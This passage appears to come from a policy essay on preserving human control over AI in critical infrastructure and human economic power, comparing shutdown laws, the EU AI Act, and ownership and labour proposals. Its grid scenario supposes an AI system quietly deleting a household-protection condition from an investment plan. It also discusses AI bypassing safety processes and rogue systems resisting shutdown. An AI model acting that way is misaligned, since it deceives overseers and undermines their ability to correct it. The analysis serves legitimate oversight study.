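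Regional bodies audit the utilities on NERC's behalf, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises NERC. Congress allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and inflation adjustments have raised the maximum to roughly $1.5 million. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million after a 2008 blackout that began when one of its engineers disabled protective equipment while looking for a fault. Canadian provinces enforce the standards under their own laws.

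### Montana's two versions

Montana nearly adopted a direct duty of human control over AI in 2025. It appeared in an unlikely place. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), which Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced, was mainly meant to protect a right to own and use computers against government restriction. One section, however, dealt with critical infrastructure that an AI system controlled "in whole or in part". It placed three duties on the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts an AI system to use, as distinct from the one that built it:

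- The deployer had to be able to disable the AI system's control and return the facility to human control "within a reasonable amount of time".
- Before a full shutdown, it had to consider, as appropriate, what the shutdown might disrupt.
- It had to adopt a risk management policy, then review and test it every year. The policy had to include a fallback and a plan for continuing to operate without the AI system.

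The third duty, the annual test, was the most valuable part of the bill. A grid company could have met the first duty with a switch that disconnected its scheduling system, even if that left three inexperienced people to run the grid. The test would have required the company to show that those people could keep the power on. But the bill had serious gaps. It did not define a reasonable time, which might be hours for a reservoir but only seconds for a grid whose frequency is collapsing. It also named no regulator to watch the test and set no penalty for failing it.

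The legislature then amended the bill, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025. The amendments removed the shutdown requirement, according to *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), an analysis by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the deployer only has to develop a risk management policy, and only "after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework. The deployer doesn't have to include a fallback, test anything or finish by a particular date. A plan it has already prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. The enacted law, like the original bill, names no enforcing body or penalty.

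The Act's drafting looks hurried. It cites an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard for AI, apparently meaning ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The same number appears in the official code, in *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025). The error probably has no practical effect, because a deployer may choose another recognised framework.

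The amendments also narrowed the section's scope from any AI system in control of a facility to "critical" systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. The Act does not define a consequential decision. It excludes systems that perform preparatory or narrow procedural tasks, in wording close to an exemption in the European Union's AI Act. The enacted version also excludes technology that gives information or recommendations in natural language, provided an acceptable-use policy forbids unlawful content.

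That last exclusion could matter a great deal in a control room. The grid company probably has to write a policy if its AI system sets the hourly schedule directly, but it may not have to if a chatbot recommends the schedule and an operator accepts it every hour for five years. The law would then miss cases in which the AI effectively makes the decisions even though a person is formally in charge.

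A less noticed change affects Montana's ability to require shutdown controls in the future. The Act says that government restrictions on the private use of computers must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. MultiState compares this to strict scrutiny, the hardest test that American courts apply to a law. The original bill's first example of a compelling interest was ensuring that AI-controlled infrastructure could be shut down and returned to human control. The enacted law replaced this with ensuring that a facility develops a risk management policy. A state agency that wanted to require a shutdown switch could still argue that it serves a compelling interest, since the Act expressly allows for interests it doesn't list. Opponents would point out that legislators removed that very example. A future legislature could restore the duty by statute, but an agency acting alone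 would have a harder time than if the Act had never passed.

Few states followed Montana at first. When MultiState published its analysis in late April 2025, the only other explicit "right to compute" proposal was a constitutional amendment in New Hampshire, which had made less progress. Arizona had just enacted a related law, but it only stopped local governments from restricting people's use of computing power at home. It included neither Montana's shutdown duty nor the policy requirement that replaced it.

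### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has what Montana's law lacks, a regulator and a fine. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems and falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

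- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they have reason to doubt it;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

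Under Article 26, the grid company, as deployer, would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It would also have to suspend the system if it had reason to think that using it as instructed posed a serious enough risk. Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. National market surveillance authorities can investigate a system and have it corrected or withdrawn.

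It is unclear how much infrastructure this duty covers. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as "safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to a legal alert on Mondaq (2026), this covers most operational AI in energy management. The Act's preamble supports a narrower reading, because it describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. The grid needs its hourly schedule to function, so a system that produces the schedule might not count. But the Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and the failure of a scheduling system might well do that. Until a court or the European Commission settles the point, a company could argue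 that the duty does not apply to its scheduling system.

The testing is also weaker than the list of duties suggests. For infrastructure systems on the high-risk list, the provider generally assesses its own compliance, without an outside inspector. A stop button can leave the AI system in a safe state without making the grid safe. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, and other EU laws require essential services to plan for continuity. But Article 14 doesn't require a deployer to show that its staff could run the service for a week without the AI system.

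The high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, have also been delayed. Mondaq reported that the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. *The National Law Review* reported that the change entered into force on 27 July. Mondaq attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and guidance, and stresses that the duties themselves are unchanged. But the 2024 Act also exempted most systems already in service when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. If that cut-off moves with the start date, a utility has another 16 months to install systems that Article 14 may never cover.

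### Guidance without penalties

Officials outside the EU have relied mainly on advice. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, co-signed by eight other bodies. The nine signatories come from seven countries. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that act on physical equipment such as valves, breakers and turbines. The guidance is addressed to the owners and operators of that equipment, so it is more relevant to control rooms than most writing about AI.

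CISA and its partners name two dangers. A model of an industrial process can drift over time until it no longer represents a turbine, for example, accurately, and an AI system can bypass a safety process. Both can happen while the system seems to be running well, when an operator would see no reason to press a stop button. According to a catalogue summary of the guidance, the agencies' recommendations include continuous monitoring and clear procedures for keeping a person in the loop. Operators are not legally required to follow this advice.

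In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile that would apply its general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure, with energy as a main focus. Mondaq expects the profile to cover predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and "graceful degradation", in which a system loses functions one at a time instead of all at once. It should also cover AI attached to old control systems, lists of the components inside an AI product, and AI agents that work with little supervision.

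The profile will be voluntary, but Mondaq argues that this label can be misleading. Insurers write NIST's recommendations into their policies, and after an accident, lawyers cite them as evidence of what reasonable care required. US pipeline security directives already let operators use a NIST framework to show that they comply. In Montana, the profile might give the weakened statute some substance, because a deployer's policy must be reasonable and take NIST's framework into account. This way of creating a duty is slow, because insurers refuse claims and courts find negligence only after something has gone wrong. Neither is likely to act over a loss of human skill that has not yet caused an accident.

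*Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, a commentary in the homeland security publication HSToday, goes further by calling on CISA and its parent department to turn voluntary advice into minimum requirements for AI agents in infrastructure. These would include a documented way for people to override consequential decisions, a log of every action an agent takes on its own, and barriers that limit the damage from a compromised agent. The log is a useful addition to Montana's original approach because it would let an inspector see how often people had overridden a decision.

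Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make the fullest case for acting soon in *Load-Bearing*, an agenda that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December 2026. They compare AI with the internet, which utilities began connecting to their systems in the 1990s, and note that utilities have struggled with its security problems ever since. They also point out that AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, while the companies that supply these increasingly need AI. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. Their recommendations are for every branch of US federal and state government, as well as businesses and non-governmental bodies, and they want them in place before changing direction becomes prohibitively expensive. They think the current boom in AI investment can pay for making systems more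 resilient, but only for a limited time.

That argument about timing counts against the enacted Montana law in particular. A company that writes its policy after deployment has already signed the contract, retrained the staff and perhaps let some of them go. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends testing the fallback first, which would let a regulator refuse permission while that would still cause little disruption.

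### Who can order a shutdown

| Rule | Who must act | What it tests | Who can order a shutdown | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC standards | Utilities and grid operators | Operators' knowledge, and a yearly switch to backup control | Reliability coordinators can disconnect equipment or customers | Up to about $1.5 million a day per violation in the US |
| Montana bill as introduced | Deployer | Yearly test of running without the AI system | Deployer only | None stated |
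| Montana law as enacted | Deployer | Nothing | Nobody named | None stated |
| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer | Mostly the provider's own assessment | Deployer's staff can stop a system, and authorities can have it withdrawn | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| CISA guidance | Owners and operators, if they choose | Continuous monitoring recommended | Nobody beyond existing law | None |
| NIST profile | Organisations that adopt it | Testing and validation, in a profile still being drafted | Nobody beyond existing law | None directly |

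Only the grid standards give an outside body the authority to issue a binding order within minutes, but that authority covers the grid and not the software. A coordinator could tell the grid company to reduce a power station's output, and could repeat the order if an AI system kept raising the output, but the standards do not specifically empower the coordinator to take that system out of service. EU authorities can remove a system from use, but an investigation takes about as long as a product recall.

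Several bills in the US Congress would create a shutdown switch at the companies that build advanced models, whereas Montana's original bill concerned the companies that use them. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in late July 2026, which would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. A bill of 15 September would have NIST write standards for controlling AI agents. Two other bills share the name AI Emergency Button Act, and an attempt to hurry one of them through the Senate failed on 16 September.

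Neither kind of rule works well without the other. Suppose the grid company's scheduling system runs on a model from an outside developer, and the government orders that developer to shut the model down. The order might be justified, but the company would still lose its scheduler through no fault of its own. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that workflows could be disrupted overnight if a model became unavailable. A developer's kill switch is therefore much safer to use when every deployer has a working fallback. If hospitals and water companies have no fallback, officials will hesitate, perhaps rightly, to use the switch.

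*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut off the electricity to a rogue AI system. The paper considers the case where a cutoff would be most useful, a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. They might also have trouble finding the right building, and in two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Reliability coordinators can disconnect large customers to protect the grid, but that power would be a weak legal basis for stopping an AI system that was not threatening the grid.

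Colgan and colleagues criticise existing proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The same criticism applies to infrastructure rules. Montana's original bill at least required deployers to practise carrying out such a decision. Article 14 details the abilities needed by the person who can stop the system, but leaves what happens in the hours after a stop to other laws.

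### What the regulator has to know

These requirements depend on a regulator that can tell whether a safeguard works or is only well documented. NERC was better placed to do this because it keeps a register of the organisations subject to its standards, its auditors come largely from the industry, and engineers had spent decades learning how grids fail. An AI regulator would often not know which companies to visit. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes limited visibility of where operators have deployed AI, how dependent they have become on it and whether they could recover from a failure. RAND Europe is working with the UK's AI Security Institute on a way to monitor all three, with detailed evidence from the energy and water sectors.

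techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper from the British technology industry's trade body, also asks government to map where AI runs and who is responsible for it, and calls for investment in regulators' technical literacy. The request is telling because it comes from the companies that would have to answer the regulators' questions. The paper notes as well that most infrastructure organisations buy AI instead of building it. The staff who buy a system could demand test results from the supplier before signing anything, so a regulator with few experts might get more from setting conditions on purchases than from inspecting systems afterwards.

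Hank Paulson, a former US Treasury secretary, proposes mandatory early reporting in a newspaper column whose Arabic title translates as "The American financial system is not keeping pace with AI". AI developers and infrastructure operators would have to report the first signs of a security breach, of dangerous behaviour by a model or of a system moving outside its set limits. He concedes that regulators are still building their technical capacity. Reports would help them, but operators can only report signs that their own staff have recognised.

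Fines also deter less when the regulator lacks expertise. Suppose a law with EU-sized penalties required the grid company to keep 40 extra operators for its fallback, at €100,000 each, or €4 million a year. If the company's turnover is €1 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million. Keeping the operators is then financially worthwhile only if the yearly chance of receiving the full fine is above 4/30, or about 13%. A regulator that only reads policy documents might never find out that the operators had left, but one that watched the company run without its AI system for a day each year almost certainly would. A modest fine with an annual drill could therefore achieve more than a huge fine without one.

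### Keeping a fallback alive

The drill also requires people to take part in it. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) argues that these workers could disappear even if AI turns out less capable than expected. Students won't pay for years of training in an occupation they expect machines to take over, and employers who expect the same will stop offering it. Something similar happened with COBOL, an old programming language that many government systems still use. Introductory courses stopped teaching it, and when 24 million American workers lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running.

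RAND proposes a reserve of critical workers in fields including grid operations. Governments would fund training places and pay experienced workers to stay. Organisations would write down their procedures, and members of the reserve would periodically renew their certificates and take part in drills. This would extend what NERC already does for operators to people whom no company currently needs on shift. RAND admits that the reserve, like a backup generator, would look unproductive until an emergency, and expects markets to provide too little of it. It also observes that much of the knowledge in these jobs is learned by doing them and is not in any manual, which is a problem for its proposal. A reservist who practises twice a year may know the procedures well but lack the feel for a particular grid that comes from running it. It is uncertain whether such reservists could take over in a real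 emergency.

No single drill will suit every sector. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems cope with uncertainty that statistics can represent but struggle with cascading failures that go beyond their training. They propose four modes of human oversight and match them to sectors by task complexity, risk and the severity of the consequences of failure. Matching oversight to the sector seems better than relying on a single phrase like "reasonable time". A grid company would need automatic protection for the first few seconds of a fault, trained staff for the next few hours, and perhaps a reserve for an outage lasting weeks.

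### Rules that survive lobbying

Montana's shutdown duty did not last long enough for anyone to test it. The bill texts show what changed but not who asked for the change, so the amendment doesn't prove that a particular industry had the duty removed. Political conditions were unfavourable in any case. Zolnikov himself complained that most states were regulating AI out of "fear-mongering" and being unfair to business, and MultiState reports that worry about competition with China had already slowed AI regulation in other states. The people a fallback would protect also don't yet know they need it, while the companies that would pay for it know who they are.

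The grid standards have lasted for nearly two decades, partly because of how NERC writes them. Industry experts draft the standards and the industry votes on them. The federal commission can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to address a problem, but it can't write its own. This process gives companies a reason to accept the rules and keeps out many that would not work. It also gives the regulated companies a large say in how strict the rules are. An AI standard written this way would probably be practical, but the companies might never approve a requirement to keep staff they all wanted to stop employing.

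Blackouts also helped bring about these requirements. The 2003 blackout was visible, had an identifiable cause and affected tens of millions of voters on one afternoon. Gradual disempowerment produces no comparable event. If an automated grid works better every year, legislators have little reason to impose costs on it, even as people lose the ability to run it without AI.

### Operational rules and strategic oversight

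Suppose the grid company meets all these requirements for ten years. Its operators hold certificates, its stop button works, and it runs the grid without AI for one day a year while an inspector watches. During those years, an AI system writes each investment plan and the board approves it after a short discussion. In one plan, the AI system removes, without mentioning it, the condition that households lose power last in a shortage. The company has still broken no operational rules, because those rules don't cover what the grid is for.

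The law that made NERC's standards mandatory expressly withholds the power to order anyone to build new power stations or lines. Companies, state regulators and legislatures make most decisions about what to build and who pays. Article 14 lets an overseer reject a system's output, but it likewise gives that person no authority over the purpose for which the company bought the system.

Operational rules protect one part of strategic oversight, the power to reverse a decision. A board or legislature can credibly threaten to replace an AI system, or to change its goals against the supplier's advice, only if the service would continue in the meantime. A fallback that inspectors have seen working is therefore the most direct answer to the irreversible dependence that Hendrycks and colleagues feared. A legal requirement for certified operators also means that the company will keep needing people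 who can refuse an unsafe order, but only while the law remains in force.

A legislature would have to regulate the decisions that set direction explicitly for the law to cover them. It could make the household rule a condition of the company's licence, so that the board could not delete it. It could also require a public hearing before the company hands a new class of decisions to an AI system, and require the supplier's contract to include a tested exit plan. These rules would not settle who owns the company or whether its customers have enough money or votes to make the regulator enforce the rules.

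## Keeping economic power in human hands

Two families of proposals aim to give people economic power over automated firms, though neither would have them operate the infrastructure again. One would give citizens part ownership of the firms, and the other would keep the firms dependent on people as customers or workers. A household that can't get the regulator to act might have more influence over the grid company if it owned part of the company, or if the company couldn't make money without it.

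### Cash, funds and shares

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the main proposals for sharing out the income of an economy in which machines do most of the work. They wrote it for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. They leave aside how the state would raise the money and how much it would raise. What separates the proposals, in their view, is mostly how far citizens control the capital itself as well as the income from it. From least control to most, they rank four options:

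- Under a universal basic income, the state pays everyone cash. People's only say over firms is the vote they already have, for legislators who can tax and regulate businesses in their territory.
- A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund that holds shares and other assets on behalf of a population. The state can then act as a shareholder as well as a lawmaker, and it keeps its votes and dividends if a firm moves abroad.
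- Under universal basic capital, each citizen personally owns assets, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies, perhaps with limits on selling them. Citizens vote and collect dividends without the state in between.
- The extreme version adds kill switches. Each citizen owns particular machines, fitted with a device that lets the owner redirect them, shut them down or destroy them.

Suppose the grid company's board wants to drop the rule that households lose power last in a shortage. People who receive only cash can complain to their representatives. If a citizens' fund holds 30% of the shares, its managers can vote against the directors, and may well win if some other shareholders join them. If a million households hold the same 30% directly, each has 0.00003% of the votes and very little reason to study the proposal. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratically run fund that used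 its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than scattered shareholdings. Shares can also lack voting rights. Their ranking therefore reflects how directly people hold capital more than how much influence they have over the company.

They also mention company structures in which minority shareholders can veto certain changes. This may be the most useful variant for infrastructure, because a veto over the household rule works as well with 1% of the shares as with 30%.

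Trammell and Ho concede that kill switches might sound cartoonish and that installing them badly in critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. They include the idea because it would replace the strike, which lets workers withhold their labour. On a power grid, though, one angry switch owner or a competent hacker could black out a town. The threat would also be credible only if the switch owners could manage without electricity for longer than the company could manage without revenue.

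Trammell and Ho give three reasons against simply handing out cash and letting people buy shares if they want them. First, people used to living on wages and trusting the state may save too little. Second, concentrated ownership can harm everyone, especially if the richest owners command fleets of autonomous drones, so each person who holds capital protects others too. Third, a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of people investing separately, and may have access to private firms that individuals don't.

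On the other hand, they point out that rich countries already make large payments to people whose labour is worth little, especially the elderly. If these payments continued in an automated economy, cash might be enough, and the case for transferring capital would be much weaker.

### How Norway's fund uses its shares

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil and gas revenue, is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. It is worth about $2.3 trillion and finances a quarter of Norwegian public spending, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Its stakes amount to about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, according to Income Magazine's *Fondul suveran al Norvegiei, de 2.300 de miliarde de dolari, ar putea*, a Romanian summary of a CNBC report.

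Politicians decide how much of the fund to hold in shares, and the finance ministry sets the index that its managers follow. The central bank, Norges Bank, runs the fund through its division Norges Bank Investment Management. Each year the division votes on 110,000 resolutions, about 440 per working day, at more than 11,000 shareholder meetings, according to its *Voting is one of our most important means of influence*. It publishes its voting intentions five days before each meeting, which gives other shareholders time to follow its lead, and it explains every vote against a board.

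Norges Bank Investment Management rarely opposes a board, however. In 2025 it voted with the board on 94% of resolutions. Its *Global voting guidelines* support directors by default, and it withholds that support when it thinks a board can't work effectively or isn't protecting shareholders' rights. It also rejects shareholder proposals that would impose a strategy on a company or prescribe detailed methods. It opposed one request for a report on how a company sources data for AI because it saw no significant gaps in how the company was handling the risk.

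Critics want more from Norway's wealth fund. IPE, a publication for pension investors, reported that the fund backed 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 the year before. The campaign group Future in Our Hands reviewed 23 priority votes at large oil and gas companies that year and found only three cases in which the fund opposed a director's re-election, according to ESG News' *Norway Wealth Fund Faces NGO Scrutiny Over Climate Voting Record*.

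The fund can also sell its shares in a company and refuse to buy more, which it calls exclusion. Until late 2025, an independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended which ones to exclude. The central bank's board made the final decisions and usually followed the council's advice. The council then published its full reasoning, which other investors could use. In August 2025 the board excluded the American manufacturer Caterpillar over the use of its bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The US government protested, and within weeks Norway's parliament suspended the system. The Norwegian government denied that it was worried about upsetting the United States, where the fund has more than half its assets.

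Another reason, the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, told parliament, was that the existing rules could force the fund to exclude some of the world's largest companies, such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon (ECO, *Noruega relaxa regras de investimento do fundo soberano*, 2025). Ten companies, mostly American technology giants, make up more than 20% of the value of the fund's shareholdings. Under the temporary rules, the council can pass on information about a company but can't recommend exclusion (Norges Bank Investment Management, *What is responsible investment?*). The fund had made no ethics-based sales under those rules by mid-October 2026.

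A government-appointed committee then proposed a permanent change, described in NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The fund would normally try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that failed. The council would still assess companies, but the central bank would decide what to do about them. The committee also warned that other governments increasingly see exclusions as political acts by the Norwegian state and may retaliate. Parliament is expected to vote on new rules in mid-2027.

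This history suggests that it would be hard to steer automated firms through a public fund. Exclusion keeps Norwegian money out of a company, but it also gives up the fund's votes there. It is hardest to use against the companies that matter most, because a fund meant to track the whole market can't easily drop a large part of it. A Norwegian voter who wanted a foreign grid company to keep its household rule would have to persuade parliament, which would have to persuade the ministry and the central bank. The bank's managers would then cast perhaps 1.5% of the votes.

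Some of this weakness comes from the fund's mandate and would not apply to every fund. Norway set up the fund to earn a return and deliberately kept its managers from running companies. A fund with larger stakes in fewer firms, and instructions to defend a few public conditions, could do much more. It would also give whoever controls the government a good deal of power over business, which is the main reason to prefer individual shareholdings.

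### A fund that pays out falls behind

A citizens' fund has to pay people something, and over time this reduces its weight among owners. Suppose all capital earns 10% a year and other owners reinvest everything. The fund earns the same 10% but pays out 3 points, so it grows by only 7%. If its share of all capital starts at *s₀* and is small, then after *t* years its share is approximately

*sₜ* = *s₀* × (1.07 / 1.10)*ᵗ*

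The fund's share of all capital falls by 2.7% a year and halves in about 25 years. With continuous compounding, it falls by 3% a year and halves in about 23 years (ln 2 / 0.03). A fund that began with 2% would have about 1% after a generation.

Meanwhile the fund and its payments would have grown more than fivefold. Citizens would be far richer but have half the voting weight, and they might not notice or mind until they needed to win a vote. English landowners similarly lived comfortably while industrialists overtook them.

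The halving time depends on the assumptions as follows, with yearly compounding throughout:

| Change to the example | Years until the fund's share halves |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| All capital earns 5% instead of 10% | 24 |
| The fund pays out 1 point instead of 3 | 76 |
| Other owners spend 1 point of their return | 37 |
| Citizens reinvest a third of their payments, counting those shares with the fund's | 38 |
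| The fund earns 8% because it can't buy the best private firms | 15 |

How fast the fund's share of capital falls depends on the gap between how much the fund reinvests and how much everyone else does, and hardly at all on the overall growth rate. The gap could easily be smaller than in the example, since rich people also spend money, give it away and divide it among their heirs. It could also be larger if the fastest-growing automated firms never sell shares to the public. A large fund's share falls a little more slowly, because its own payouts slow the growth of total capital. A fund that starts with 20% of all capital takes about 29 years to fall to 10%.

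Norway's record suggests that a fund won't do much to close the gap by investing better than the market. The Norwegian government reports that about 97% of its fund's value comes from the money paid in and the return on the ministry's index, which leaves about 3% for the managers' skill.

Adding new money to the fund would work better. To hold its share of all capital steady, the fund needs a yearly levy on everyone else's capital equal to its payout rate multiplied by its share. If it holds 20% of all capital and pays out 3% a year, the levy is 0.6%. That is a modest tax, but the state would have to collect it every year from owners whose share of capital could otherwise grow.

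A smaller share also matters less if the fund's powers don't depend on it. If the law gives the fund a veto over changes to the household rule, the fund keeps that veto however small its share becomes.

### Industries that need people as customers

Ownership gives people a claim on automated firms that may not otherwise need them. Critch would rather keep some firms that still need people, and he wants to strengthen industries such as health care, farming, education and entertainment.

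A company that treats patients makes money only while there are patients who can pay. It therefore has a commercial interest in policies that keep people alive and solvent, and it has lobbyists who can push for them. Critch calls the goal "regulatory capture by humanity", after the usual term for an industry winning over its regulator. He thinks this would require worldwide coordination to give such industries permanent priority. He also thinks they would need to gain a large enough share of the benefits of AI within about five years of 2024 for people to keep pace with machines.

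Critch prefers to start with business rather than legislation because he thinks products change minds faster than arguments do. In his view, ChatGPT did more to make people take AI seriously than all the policy papers before it. A useful product also pays for itself, and its makers have their own reasons to campaign for good rules. Critch has acted on this view by founding a company that uses AI to gather patients' medical records, research their questions and prepare them for appointments. This suggests he means it, though it also gives him a stake in the conclusion.

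An advantage of Critch's plan is that it needs people as customers, so it would still work if machines did all the nursing and surgery. But if wages disappear, patients' money has to come from taxes, a citizens' fund or savings, so the plan depends on one of the ownership or payment schemes already being in place. Publicly funded hospitals would certainly lobby for health budgets. They would have much less reason to lobby for patients to have a say over the power grid, beyond making sure that the hospital itself stayed connected.

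One reader asked Critch how people could sustain this kind of influence if they had no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that he had no model of how they could. He said that, almost by definition, people must keep some economic or political power over machines or die out, and that they still have some final influence in health care because they are its end consumers.

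Most of the objection stands even if that reply is right. Care industries can't create power for people who have none, but they might help people keep the power they still have, so the plan can only work if it starts before that power is lost. Another reader doubted that this would last, because machines can multiply so quickly that any industry tied to human needs would soon be tiny by comparison. The arithmetic is the same as for the fund. If care industries make up 20% of the economy and grow by 3% a year while everything else grows by 10%, they will make up less than 5% after 25 years.

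An industry's political influence, however, doesn't shrink in proportion to its economic size. Farming accounts for less than 2% of the European Union's output, yet farm policy takes nearly a third of the EU budget. Small industries can win generous support from governments if they are well organised. But European farmers win these payments from governments that still need votes, and Critch's industries would have to keep winning support after it had become doubtful that governments needed votes.

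### Keeping people useful at work

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, want to keep people useful as workers for as long as possible. The title is their name for the loss of incentive in step 2, which they compare to the effect of oil wealth on governments. They argue that better institutions alone won't hold once that incentive is gone, so they want to preserve it through the kinds of technology people build. Their programme has three parts, which they call avert, diffuse and democratize.

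"Avert" means preventing disasters without putting AI under the control of a single authority. Drago and Laine expect that after an AI-assisted pandemic or a serious attack, governments would take control of the technology and keep it, leaving everyone else powerless. They therefore want governments to fund defences on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped COVID-19 vaccines into production. These defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing wastewater for new diseases and using AI to rewrite old, insecure software. They are particularly worried about old code that controls physical infrastructure and belongs to organisations with little technical skill.

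"Diffuse" means spreading AI widely, in two stages. For now, developers would build tools that make people better at their jobs instead of agents that replace them. Examples include programs that a small firm can train on its own local knowledge. The grid company might use a system that shows engineers the likely effects of each schedule and lets them choose. Later, when few people can compete with machines at anything, each person would have an AI system closely fitted to their judgement and tastes, which would trade and work on their behalf. The person would keep the income, and the state would tax the person rather than the system.

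They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on boards or serving as senior executives. They admit that this sounds silly now, but want the principle in law before companies are tempted to do these things. Under the ban, a human would formally run the grid company, but a director could still sign whatever an AI adviser recommends, so the ban alone would not ensure that humans make the decisions. Its greater value may be that a court would always have a person to hold responsible.

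"Democratize" covers reforms that would make governments harder to buy and quicker to act, including campaign finance laws, anti-corruption laws and faster courts and legislatures. Drago and Laine also want governments to prepare for a time when many people produce little of economic value. They suggest a constitutional duty to meet basic needs, or a public fund that holds stakes in highly automated companies and must pay a set percentage directly to citizens. The fund would face the payout problem unless its rules also provided for new money.

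Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives economic reasons not to rely on people staying useful. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, that the supply of computing keeps growing, and that markets are competitive. Let *α* be the computing needed to replace an hour of someone's work, and *A* the output that one unit of computing produces. The hourly wage can't stay above *A* × *α*, because an employer would save money by using the computing instead. If replacing an hour of a grid engineer's work takes computing that could otherwise produce €60 of output, the engineer won't earn more than €60 an hour for long.

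In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before AGI, but they stop rising with the economy because each wage has a ceiling, while the supply of computing can grow without limit. If 100 units of computing could replace all human work and the economy has 100 more, labour's share of income is at most a half. With 900 more it is at most a tenth, and with 9,900 more at most a hundredth.

Some jobs may remain wholly human because automating them isn't worth the computing power. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality and perhaps the work of judges. But he concludes that machines will eventually do all the work an economy can't grow without, though people may work alongside them. This "bottleneck work" includes producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, making decisions and keeping order. If he is right, people will keep a monopoly mainly in jobs where a strike would do the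 least damage.

He doesn't think care work is exempt from automation either. He argues that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch, and that few parents would refuse a sick child the best treatment available because a machine provided it. This is a problem for anyone who expects nursing to keep large numbers of people in work. It is less of a problem for Critch's plan, which depends more on there being human patients than on employing human nurses.

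Restrepo's result describes a long-run limit and gives no date for reaching it. He cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and at least 10¹⁶ for one human brain. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all the computers. The comparison is crude and the supply of computing is growing fast, but there could still be a long period in which human work is worth a great deal. The model also omits laws that reserve jobs for people, such as the rule that certified operators must staff a grid control room.

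Drago and Laine mostly agree about the long run. They say that making people more productive is not a lasting fix, but defend it as a way to gain time for political reform and for more people to acquire a stake in the AI economy. They also admit that it could increase inequality by rewarding the most talented, though they think governments would still invest in everyone's education if even a few people remained economically valuable.

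AI systems will probably be able to do year-long software tasks sooner than Drago and Laine estimated. In April 2025 they wrote that it would be almost nine years before AI could complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a person a year. They based this on a trend in which the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months. By May 2026, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the doubling time at the same success rate at 4.2 months. At that pace, the nine years would shrink to a little over five. Drago and Laine expect vaguer work that depends on local knowledge to take longer to automate, which is plausible for much of what grid engineers do.

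### What each strategy takes for granted

| Strategy | Property rights | Human labour | Enforcement | Step disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Firms stay within reach of the tax authorities | Can be worthless | The state goes on paying people it doesn't need | 3, through votes alone |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Courts at home and abroad honour the fund's shares | Can be worthless | Voters control the managers, who use their votes | 3 |
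| Citizen shareholding | Courts honour millions of small holdings, and people keep them | Can be worthless | Company law protects small owners | 3 |
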